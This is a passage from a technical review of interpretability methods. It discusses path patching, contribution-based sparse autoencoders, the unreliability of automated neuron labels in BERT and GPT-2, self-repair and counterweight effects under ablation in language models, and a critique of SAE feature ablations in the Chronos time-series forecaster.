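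Liu and colleagues tested whether the opposing paths in the digit classifier are real effects or just terms in a formula. They used path patching, which replaces what travels along chosen paths with its value on the baseline input and leaves all other paths alone. They patched all of their chosen neuron's excitatory paths together, then all its inhibitory paths, for all 100 combinations of image and score. The output changed by close to the total predicted from the contributions. This is good evidence that both sets of paths affected the output, at least for that neuron.

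The effects of patching paths one at a time do not generally add up to the output. In a small example from Liu and colleagues, the output is $a + b - ab$, which is 1 when both inputs are 1. The two direct paths contribute 1 each and the two paths through the product contribute −½ each, for a total of 1. But patching either path through the product removes the whole product, because it is 0 when either input is 0. Each of those paths therefore has an effect of −1 when patched alone, and the four effects add up to 0.

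*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes several other methods that already separated positive and negative effects because cancellation can mislead. Cancellation also affects maps of which pixels matter. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that positive and negative scores can cancel for pixels that the model demonstrably responds to.

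### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

Path contributions show how one node's effects combine. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) look for groups of nodes that act together. Three of the five authors also worked on the path study, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

Researchers usually find such groups by training a sparse autoencoder on activations. Melander and colleagues object that activations reflect only what drives a node, not its effect on the output. For example, an edge detector may be active all over a photograph even though only the edges on one object affect the label. They therefore computed contributions and trained the autoencoder on those instead. Each group it found, which they call a mode, is a set of filters that tend to contribute together.

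They ran 50,000 photographs through ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. For each photograph, they measured how much every filter in a layer contributed to the score of the top-ranked label. Fewer filters had large contributions than had large activations. In early layers, filters with large positive contributions in some parts of an image tended to have large negative contributions in others. This correlation was weaker in later layers, where a filter's contributions more often had the same sign.

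Modes of contributions matched particular labels better than modes of activations did, especially in the middle layers. This result is weaker than it looks because each contribution was measured against the label the network had chosen, so the contributions already contained information about the label.

The interventions are better evidence. For each label, Melander and colleagues found the mode that matched it best and removed the filters with the most weight in that mode. In one case, removing 2 percent of the filters greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widow spiders but had little effect on other labels. Keeping only those filters produced a network that could recognise little except black widows. Across the labels they sampled, contribution modes identified the necessary filters more reliably than activation modes, so the researchers could remove fewer filters to stop the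 network recognising a label.

The results for the transformer ViT-B were weaker. In the values that pass from one block of layers to the next, activation modes matched labels better than contribution modes did. Yet in the deeper half of the network, ablating a label's activation mode harmed other labels more than that one. Melander and colleagues suggest that the most active features counted against the label they represented. If so, labelling those features correctly would have misled an analyst about their effect, as with the hot-day node on the public holiday.

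Their modes, however, are best understood as groups of filters that support an output. The modes cannot show how other filters counteract that support, because the main analysis uses only positive contributions. The researchers also added up each filter's contributions over the whole image, so a filter that raised the score in one corner and lowered it in another could appear to do little.

### What carries over to forecasters

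The formulas also apply to forecasters, since they require only a network with gradients and a single number to explain. In any forecaster with at least two hidden layers, as in a classifier, a node can have strong effects along different paths that cancel, so an ablation that barely changes the forecast does not prove that the node is unused.

The ratio of 6.2 in the retina model does not show how often this happens in forecasters. The retina model is more like a forecaster than the digit classifier is, because it turns a window of recent data into a quantity that varies over time. But it predicts a cell's response to film that has already been shown, and the median correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses was only 0.42.

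Forecasting networks also differ from classifiers in what counts as an effect. A classifier chooses the label with the highest score, so a node that raises every score equally does not change the choice. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a node's average contribution over all the labels. In a forecasting network, a node that adds the same amount to every hour of tomorrow's predicted demand does change the forecast, and subtracting the average would hide that effect.

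A forecast for many hours has no single score to explain, so the analyst must choose one. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses half the sum of the squared forecast values, which it calls forecast energy. This measures the forecast's size but not its direction. In the demand forecaster, ablating the holiday node changed the forecast from −1.5 to +1.5 GW. The energy is 1.125 in both cases, so by this measure the driving node had no effect. A daily total can also hide effects, because a node that adds 2 GW in the morning and removes 2 GW in the evening contributes zero. Calculating each hour's contribution separately avoids both problems.

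Forecasting also needs its own baseline. A black image can reasonably represent no information, but zero demand would be an extraordinary event. *TIMING* (2025) says that applications to time series typically use zero, which may represent an average value if the data have been rescaled. The forecast-energy study uses each input series' average over the recent window, so its scores explain how the forecast differs from the one the network would make if each series stayed flat at that average.

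Successive values in a time series often carry much of the same information, which makes single ablations less reliable. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, found that testing a forecaster's inputs one at a time underestimated the importance of those that could substitute for each other. Their Shapley values preserved the signs and the total of the inputs' effects, and ranked the inputs more reliably in tests that replaced inputs with their means. They tested only inputs, but hidden nodes that respond to neighbouring hours could also substitute for each other, as the two nodes in the maximum network did.

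## Language-model neurons with unreliable descriptions and offset effects

A language model is also a forecaster, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. These models can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers have automated labelling them and then tested whether the labels are accurate. They have also found that ablating part of a language model can change the output much less than that part contributed, because later parts offset the loss.

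### Labels drawn from the strongest activations

Researchers usually label a neuron by running a large collection of texts through the model, picking out the few that activate the neuron most, and describing what those texts have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a 2018 language model, using several collections of text instead of one.

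Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the most activating sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940 and a record contract in 2010. In three examples from novels, characters took a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. An analyst who had only one of these collections could have labelled the neuron confidently, but the label would have depended on the collection.

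To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 neurons at random and showed two annotators the ten sentences that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions, which are sums of all the layer's neurons with random weights. They also mixed in sets of ten random sentences, without telling the annotators which sets these were.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
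|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The annotators found fewer patterns in the random sentences than in the top sentences, so they were not imagining the patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron itself has a special meaning. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections in the study.

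Geometry is part of the explanation. BERT gives sentences with similar meanings similar activations, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so it has its own group of extreme sentences. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so a label based on the collection with lower activations described only moderate activations.

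Some neurons did respond to the same thing across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. In both the novels and one set of Wikipedia passages, 7.4 percent did, compared with about 6 percent expected if the trends were unrelated. But most of the shared trends ran in the same direction in both collections, which chance alone would not produce.

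An analyst can easily make the same mistake with a forecasting network. If the demand records cover only July and August, the days that most activate a hot-day node may all fall in the school holidays, and "school holiday" will look like a good label for the node.

### Labels tested by observation and by intervention

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in the 2019 model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each label to guess the neuron's activations on ten text excerpts, and the label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 labels that scored at least 0.8. Only 0.6 percent of the labels scored that high.

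They first tested whether each label matched its neuron's activity. They had another model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that the label covered, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. They then searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. On average, a neuron was active for 64 percent of the examples its label covered, and the label covered 50 percent of the examples that activated the neuron. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

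Huang and colleagues combine the two percentages into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect label. The average was 0.56, against zero when they paired labels with neurons at random. The labels were therefore informative, but wrong too often to rely on. GPT-4's own scores did not help identify the better labels, since their correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 labels had high GPT-4 scores, which would weaken any correlation.

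A label can get a high score and still be wrong because the ten excerpts rarely test it. Five of them contain the neuron's strongest activations and five are random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt that contains "2001" can expose the error. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

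$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the test has about a 0.5 percent chance of catching a label that is wrong half the time.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the neurons as the labels suggested. They chose tasks that GPT-2 XL performed reliably, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". In this example, they replaced some neurons' activations with those produced by the year 2000 and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. For each task, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how strongly GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, then intervened on increasing shares of the ranked neurons.

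On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but much worse than simply choosing the neurons whose measured activity best matched the concept in the test sentences. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that matched best accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The model therefore did use neurons that carried the concept, but choosing by label missed them.

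No single neuron changed the model's answer on any task. This test is demanding, because a neuron can contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone. Bills and colleagues also drew their labels only from the inputs that activated each neuron, so the labels were not designed to describe its effect on the answer. The first test is therefore the fairer criticism of the labels, but the second is still a reason not to use them to explain outputs.

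Both studies used models that are now outdated, and newer labelling tools such as *ADAG* also describe a neuron's effect on the output. Tests by Oikarinen and colleagues showed that scoring the labels was still a problem in 2025.

### What a guarantee for a label covers

A label may fit the inputs an analyst has tried but not others. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) give an upper bound on this gap in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because the analyst searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches a neuron, rather than searching for a network that matches a human concept.

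Let $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ be the true similarity between a neuron $f$ and a concept $c$, and $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c)$ the similarity measured on a sample of inputs. For a list of $|C|$ concepts, Yan and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_{c}\ \big|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c) - \mathrm{sim}(f,c)\big| \le r.$$

The size of $r$ depends on the measure of similarity. For accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which the concept is present and the neuron active, or both are not, a sample of $n$ inputs gives

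$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.023. The label that scores best on the sample is then at most 0.046 ($2r$) less accurate than the best label on the list.

Accuracy gives a tight limit, but a poor label can still score well on it. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a neuron is active on 5 percent of inputs and a rare concept is present in 0.1 percent. As a label for the neuron, the concept is 95 percent accurate, because on most inputs the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. Yet the concept is present in fewer than 2 percent of the inputs that activate the neuron.

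AUROC, a more demanding measure, is the chance that the neuron is more active on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it. Its limit depends on how common the concept is. For a concept that appears in one in a thousand inputs, the same sample gives an $r$ of 0.73, which is useless for a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

The proof assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the inputs are independent draws from the population the label is meant to describe. If no concept on the list is right, the proof guarantees only the best available match. It doesn't cover the BERT case, because a guarantee based on a sample of Quora questions doesn't extend to Wikipedia. Forecasting data usually violate the independence assumption. A hot hour tends to follow another hot hour, so 10,000 consecutive hours of demand provide far less information than 10,000 independent inputs.

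Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They resample the inputs 100 times with replacement, label the neuron again each time, and count how often each label comes up. They then report a set of labels, adding the most frequent ones until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the right concept is among the candidates and beats every other by a known margin, they can calculate a minimum probability that the set contains it.

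They applied this to two labelling methods on three image classifiers. The figures are averages over neurons.

| Classifier | Method | How often the top label came up | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 | NetDissect | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | NetDissect | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.6 |
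| ConvNeXt-Base | NetDissect | 27.8% | 7.0 |

In the last row, the most common label came up in little more than a quarter of the runs, so a single run would usually have produced a different one. But a stable label can still be unreliable, because every resample comes from the same collection. Resampling the Quora questions, for example, would probably have kept returning a label about songs.

Yan and colleagues call a label faithful when it is similar to the neuron's activation, so their guarantee supports a response claim but does not cover the neuron's effect on the output. They tested the guarantee only on image classifiers, though the mathematics applies to any unit that produces one number, including an SAE feature.

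### Readable labels in untrained networks

Random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its neurons, which raises the question of whether readable labels require training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. Automated interpretability scores for the features did not distinguish these networks from trained ones.

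A small example shows how this can happen. Give a node in the demand forecaster random weights, so that with temperature $T$ and share of closed workplaces $c$ it computes

$$h = \max(0,\ 0.4T - 1.3c - 9).$$

On an ordinary working day, this node is active only above 22.5 degrees. "Hot day" is a good label for it, even though the network is untrained and the node's outgoing weight is unrelated to demand. The node can be labelled this way because temperature is one of the inputs. Text has much more structure than two weather and calendar variables, and some of that structure can remain after random mixing.

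The label correctly describes what the neuron responds to, but it is not evidence that the network has learned anything. Scoring labels for an untrained copy of the network shows how much of a high score comes from the data and the labelling method. Only the difference between the two networks' scores is evidence of what training added.

### Direct and total effect

A correct label leaves open what a node does to the output. In a deep network, this depends on whether the later layers may react. Suppose we change a node's activation from $h_j$ to a baseline value $\tilde{h}_j$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow two definitions from the study of causation:

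$$\text{total effect} = \hat{y}(\tilde{h}_j,\ \text{later nodes recomputed}) - \hat{y}$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \hat{y}(\tilde{h}_j,\ \text{all other nodes held at their original values}) - \hat{y}$$

Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The two are equal in the two-node demand forecaster, whose output is a sum.

Direct effects are easy to calculate in a transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. The model rescales the final total and multiplies it by fixed weights to get a score, called a logit, for each possible token. Apart from the rescaling, a logit is therefore the sum of the direct contributions of the model's parts.

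McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to show how a large direct effect can go with a total effect of zero. An early node $x$ carries a signal, a later node $f$ reacts to it, and the output is $x + f$. In one version, $f$ always erases $x$. In the other, $f$ does nothing unless $x$ goes missing, and then replaces it. With a signal of 3:

| | $x$ | $f$ | Output | $f$ after ablating $x$ | Output after ablating $x$ |
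|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The direct effect of ablating $x$ is −3 in both versions, and the total effect is zero. In the self-repair version, $x$ supplied the entire output of the intact network, but an analyst who saw only the ablation result would call it unused. A small ablation effect is therefore evidence that the output did not depend on the node, but not that the node contributed nothing to it.

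### How much later layers make up for

Direct and total effects also differ in large models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They measured the direct contributions of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons. Just 45 of these components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80 percent of the total positive contribution to the right letter.

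Lieberum and colleagues then replaced the output of each of the 45 parts, one at a time, with its output on another question and let the rest of the model recompute. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, so ranking the parts by ablation would have undervalued them. The team had no satisfying explanation for the difference. They suggested that later parts might reduce overconfidence in the answers, but did not test this, and they warned that mixing activations from two questions could itself have distorted the result. A head in layer 24 had a large total effect mainly because it passed information about the right answer to other heads, so ranking by direct effect would have undervalued it.

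McGrath and colleagues systematically measured how later layers respond to the ablation of an earlier one in a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. They used 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as an athlete's sport. For each prompt, they ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then recorded how the direct contributions of all later layers changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the model's favoured token, also lowered it less.

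For ablations of the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70 percent of the loss, so an ablation there would show less than a third of what the layer had contributed directly. The compensation was also predictable from the layer's direct effect, with a linear fit explaining 92 percent of the variance at layer 23 of 32. Ablating very late layers produced little compensation because few layers remained to provide it.

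An earlier theory had blamed dropout, but the Chinchilla model had no dropout in its training, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the total effect of the ablation minus its direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60 percent of the head's contribution.

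Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, mostly for attention heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, self-repair could be near zero on one token and more than make up for the loss on the next, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. No single percentage can therefore correct an ablation result for self-repair.

Some of the repair needed no reaction from any later head or neuron. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$, before it calculates the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

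$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the direct effect of the ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 percent change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. The size of the rescaling effect depends on the baseline value. On the tokens where one head contributed most, the stream shrank 91 percent of the time when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, 99 percent when they used its mean, and every time when they used zero. The same effect can occur in any forecaster that rescales its activations before the output.

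### Opposition that was there before the ablation

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that it has one. In its account, later parts of the network counteract the signal all the time, not in reaction to damage, and ablating the signal's source stops that counteraction.

An ordinary ablation cannot settle this, because it shows how a part behaves only when the signal is present and when it is removed. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the answer.

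For a given statement, let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. Ahmad and colleagues set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

They call $\lambda$ the dose. It is +1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has its value for the opposite statement. Any ablation amounts to some dose, which need not be the one the analyst intended. Take a neuron with an activation of 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one:

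| Activation put in | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −5 | +5 |

Setting this neuron to zero makes its signal five times as strong instead of removing it. The signal also reverses on the true statement, while on the false statement it keeps its direction. This is a more severe form of the baseline problem in the two-node forecaster, because one ablation can push two inputs in opposite directions.

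At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or direction supported the right answer. A backup that switches on only when needed would contribute nothing at first and then rise. The network that output the larger of two nodes behaves like this: as node C falls from 3.0 GW, node D makes no difference until C drops below 2.8. A part that opposes the signal all along should instead follow a straight line,

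$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is what it contributes at dose zero. A negative slope $\gamma$ makes it a counterweight, whose support for the right answer grows as the core's signal weakens.

Of 81 later directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. In the intact Gemma model, one neuron reduced the combined margin for the right answers by 2.1, compared with a total margin of 9.5. As the team weakened and then reversed the core's signal, this neuron came to support the right answers.

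If this account is right, a part can be in use even when ablating it has little effect. If a backup switches on only after the ablation, the ablated network behaves differently from the one under study. If a counterweight was already opposing the part, the small effect is a fair measure of the part's net influence in the intact network, but it hides large gross contributions, as with the cancelling paths in image classifiers.

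The evidence is good for the task Ahmad and colleagues studied, but it does not yet cover self-repair in general. All four models answered the same kind of true-or-false question, and the team chose the 81 directions because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood. The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and zero ablation can fall well outside that range. In an older, much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also have not shown that counterweights explain the erratic results on ordinary text.

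They also found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. Both figures may be right, because swapping a neuron's value for its value on a similar statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream much, whereas removing a head's output usually does.

Counterweights can also mislead people who label neurons. Ahmad and colleagues could read words such as "true" and "false" directly from the output weights of the directions they selected, yet many of these directions either did not support the right answer in the intact model or worked against it. Labelling counterweights from their inputs may be no easier. McGrath and colleagues point out that neurons that erase earlier signals may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the rest of the model's computations.

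## Chronos, where well-labelled features matter less to the forecast

Chronos is a family of forecasting models built like language models, with measurements in place of words. *Chronos* (2024) describes training T5, an existing language-model architecture, on a large collection of public and artificial time series. A Chronos model can forecast a new series without further training. The largest of the T5-based Chronos models, Chronos-T5-Large, has 710 million parameters.

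Chronos turns measurements into tokens in two steps. First it divides the series by the average size of its past values. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) gives the formula for a history of $C$ values:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{s}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|x_i|$$

Chronos scales electricity demand of 20, 30 and 40 GW by dividing each value by their average absolute value, 30 GW, which gives 0.67, 1 and 1.33. It then puts each scaled value into one of 4,096 bins and uses the bin's number as the token.

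In Chronos-T5-Large, a 24-layer encoder processes the history, and a 24-layer decoder produces the forecast one token at a time. Attention heads pass information from the encoder to the decoder in a step called cross-attention. The model samples each new token from a probability distribution and converts the tokens back to values (*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, 2025). Running it several times therefore gives several possible futures.

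### Labelling 49,152 features

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from each of six points in Chronos-T5-Large. Three points were in the encoder, after blocks 5 (early), 11 (middle) and 23 (final). The other three were in the decoder, after blocks 11 and 23 and at the cross-attention output of block 11. Each SAE reconstructs an activation of 1,024 numbers from 8,192 features, so the six have 49,152 features in total.

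These SAEs have no penalty on the size of the feature activations. They keep the 64 largest and set the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}},\ 64\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $z$ is the list of feature activations, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ come from training.

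Mishra labelled the features using artificial series with known properties, such as an upward trend, a seasonal cycle or a level shift (a sudden move to a new level). Each feature got the label of the property that its activation correlated with best, or no label if that correlation fell below a threshold. Overall, 17.2 percent of the features received one of the ten labels. The share was highest in the final encoder layer, at 59.8 percent, compared with 25.8 percent in the middle encoder layer and 4.9 percent in the early one. It was between 3.1 and 5.5 percent at the three decoder points.

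A label assigned this way is only fairly weak support for a claim about what a feature responds to. In the middle layer, 1,024 features were labelled as upward level shifts, but fewer than ten as downward shifts. A layer that detects abrupt changes would presumably need both. The imbalance may arise because many of the 1,024 respond to high values, which follow an upward shift. An untrained copy of Chronos, the control used earlier for language models, would show how many labels come from the artificial series alone.

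Mishra reports that 4.8 percent of features were active at all in the early layer, 23.3 percent in the middle layer and 54.0 percent in the final layer. These shares nearly match the shares of features with labels. The final layer's SAE may therefore have more labelled features mainly because more of its features are active, rather than because they represent richer content. If so, an active feature is about equally easy to label in all three layers.

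### The forecast error

Mishra tested the features by ablating them and measuring the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, a standard error measure for forecasts that consist of a range of possible values. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecast gives to a value of $x$ or less, and let $y$ be the value that actually occurs. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

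where $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 1 if $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term on the right is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. The second allows for the spread of the draws themselves. A lower score is better, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

Suppose four draws for tomorrow's demand are 28, 30, 32 and 34 GW, and actual demand is 31 GW. The average distance from the outcome is 2. The average distance between two draws, counting each draw's distance from itself, is 2.5, so the CRPS is 2 − 2.5/2 = 0.75. If all four draws had been 29, the average distance from the outcome would still be 2, but the distance between draws would be 0, so the CRPS would be 2.

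CRPS measures a forecast's accuracy, so it can stay the same even when an ablation changes the forecast. For example, if the outcome is 31 GW and an ablation moves all four draws from 29 GW to 33 GW, the CRPS stays at 2 GW.

### The contrast between the middle and final layers

Mishra ran the ablations on ETT, a widely used set of records from electricity transformers, and forecast 64 steps ahead. The main tests used 256 windows of data and four draws per forecast. In each of the three encoder layers, Mishra chose 64 features by decoder norm, the size of the weights that map a feature back into the network.

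In the single-feature tests, Mishra set one feature to zero, reconstructed the activation from the rest and used the result in place of the original activation in the network. Mishra repeated this in a larger sweep of 200 features of the final layer, with 1,024 windows and eight draws, bringing the total to 392 ablations. In the progressive tests, Mishra removed more and more features together, up to 64.

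| | Early (block 5) | Middle (block 11) | Final (block 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a label | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% |
| Median rise in CRPS, one feature removed | 0.95 | 1.26 | 2.98 |
| Mean rise | 3.05 | 5.15 | 3.73 |
| Largest rise | 26.32 | 38.61 | 11.65 |
| CRPS at the start of the progressive test | 7.05 | 2.61 | 3.62 |
| CRPS with 64 features removed | 21.54 | 25.32 | 2.73 |

Removing 64 features from the middle layer made the error almost ten times as large. Removing 64 from the final layer, where most features have labels, reduced the error by about a quarter.

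The progressive tests suggest, at least for the features Mishra removed, that an analyst looking for an explanation would be wrong to start with the final layer just because it has the most labels. Sixty-four features are a smaller share of the active features in the final layer (about 1.4 percent) than in the middle one (about 3.4 percent), which could explain some of the contrast, but probably not most of it. When Mishra removed 200 features from the final layer, about 4.5 percent of the active ones, the error went from 3.59 to 3.58.

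### Why every ablation raised the error

All 392 single-feature ablations raised the CRPS. Mishra concludes that every tested feature carries information that the model uses and can't recover from the others. The larger sweep of the final layer casts doubt on this. Removing each of its 200 features alone raised the CRPS by an average of 2.37 (median 2.37, maximum 2.44), but removing all 200 together changed the error by only −0.01.

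If the features themselves caused those increases, removing any one of the 200 would have to raise the error by about 2.37, and removing the other 199 as well would have to raise it no further. A simpler explanation is that something common to all of Mishra's ablated runs raised the error by about that much.

The obvious candidate is the SAE. Its reconstruction is inexact, and every ablated run used the reconstruction, whereas the comparison run was the original model with no SAE in it. Write $E_{\text{orig}}$ for the error of the original model, $E_{\text{SAE}}$ for the error with the SAE inserted and nothing removed, and $E_{\text{SAE}\setminus j}$ for the error with feature $j$ removed as well. The reported increase is then the sum of two parts:

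$$E_{\text{SAE}\setminus j} - E_{\text{orig}} = \big(E_{\text{SAE}} - E_{\text{orig}}\big) + \big(E_{\text{SAE}\setminus j} - E_{\text{SAE}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the error added by using the SAE at all, and it is the same for every feature in a layer. Only the second bracket measures the effect of feature $j$. If the first is 2.37, a feature with no effect will still appear to raise the error by 2.37.

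This is an inference, because Mishra does not report a run with the SAE inserted and nothing removed. Without that control, some other difference between the ablated runs and the comparison run could also be responsible. The control is easy to run, and *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) includes it in a study of another forecaster, PatchTST. An SAE for a forecaster can be inexact enough to matter. *TimeSAE*, which applies the method to the pretrained forecaster MOMENT, reports an $R^2$ of 0.79, so about a fifth of the variation in the activations is missing from the reconstruction.

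The starting errors in the progressive tests fit the same explanation. If the tests had started from the original model, all three layers would have had about the same starting error. They started at 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62, so something specific to each layer had already raised the error. Mishra's list of checkpoints begins with one feature removed, so each starting figure probably includes both the error added by the SAE and the effect of removing that feature.

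This changes the meaning of the improvement in the final layer. Mishra suggests that the layer contains features that help with other kinds of data but get in the way on ETT, so removing them adapts the model to the task. But the drop in error from 3.62 to 2.73 is relative to a run that already contained the SAE. In the larger sweep, subtracting the common increase of 2.37 from the starting error of 3.59 gives an error of about 1.22 for the original model. That sweep used more windows and more draws, so the figure may not apply exactly to the smaller test. If it is roughly right, the forecasts with 64 features removed still had more than twice the original model's error. Removing the features may have undone some of the damage done by the SAE without making Chronos any better at forecasting transformer data.

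### What remains of the middle layer's importance

Any error the SAE itself adds is the same for every feature in a layer, so it cannot explain why one feature in the middle layer raised the error by 38.61 when the median rise was 1.26. It also cancels out in the progressive tests, because the SAE is present at both the start and the end. The middle layer's rise from 2.61 to 25.32 is therefore better evidence than the 100 percent figure that Mishra puts first.

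The single-feature results in that layer are less solid. Removing feature 4616 alone raised the error by 38.61, more than removing all 64 features together did. If feature 4616 was one of the 64, as it should have been if both tests used the same ranking, then removing the other 63 as well reduced the error by about 14. Some of those 63 may have been counteracting feature 4616, like the nodes with opposite signs in the demand forecaster. Without feature 4616, they would have pushed the forecast too far in their own direction, so removing them would have helped.

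Chance is another possible explanation. In the final layer, the smaller test found effects as large as 11.65, but none of the 200 features in the larger sweep had an effect above 2.44. If the 200 included the original 64, the largest effect mostly disappeared when Mishra used more data. Mishra calls the smaller tests "directional but statistically limited", and the middle layer had only the smaller tests. It would help to separate the two explanations if the ablation of feature 4616 were repeated with more windows and draws, and the feature were then removed together with each of the others in turn.

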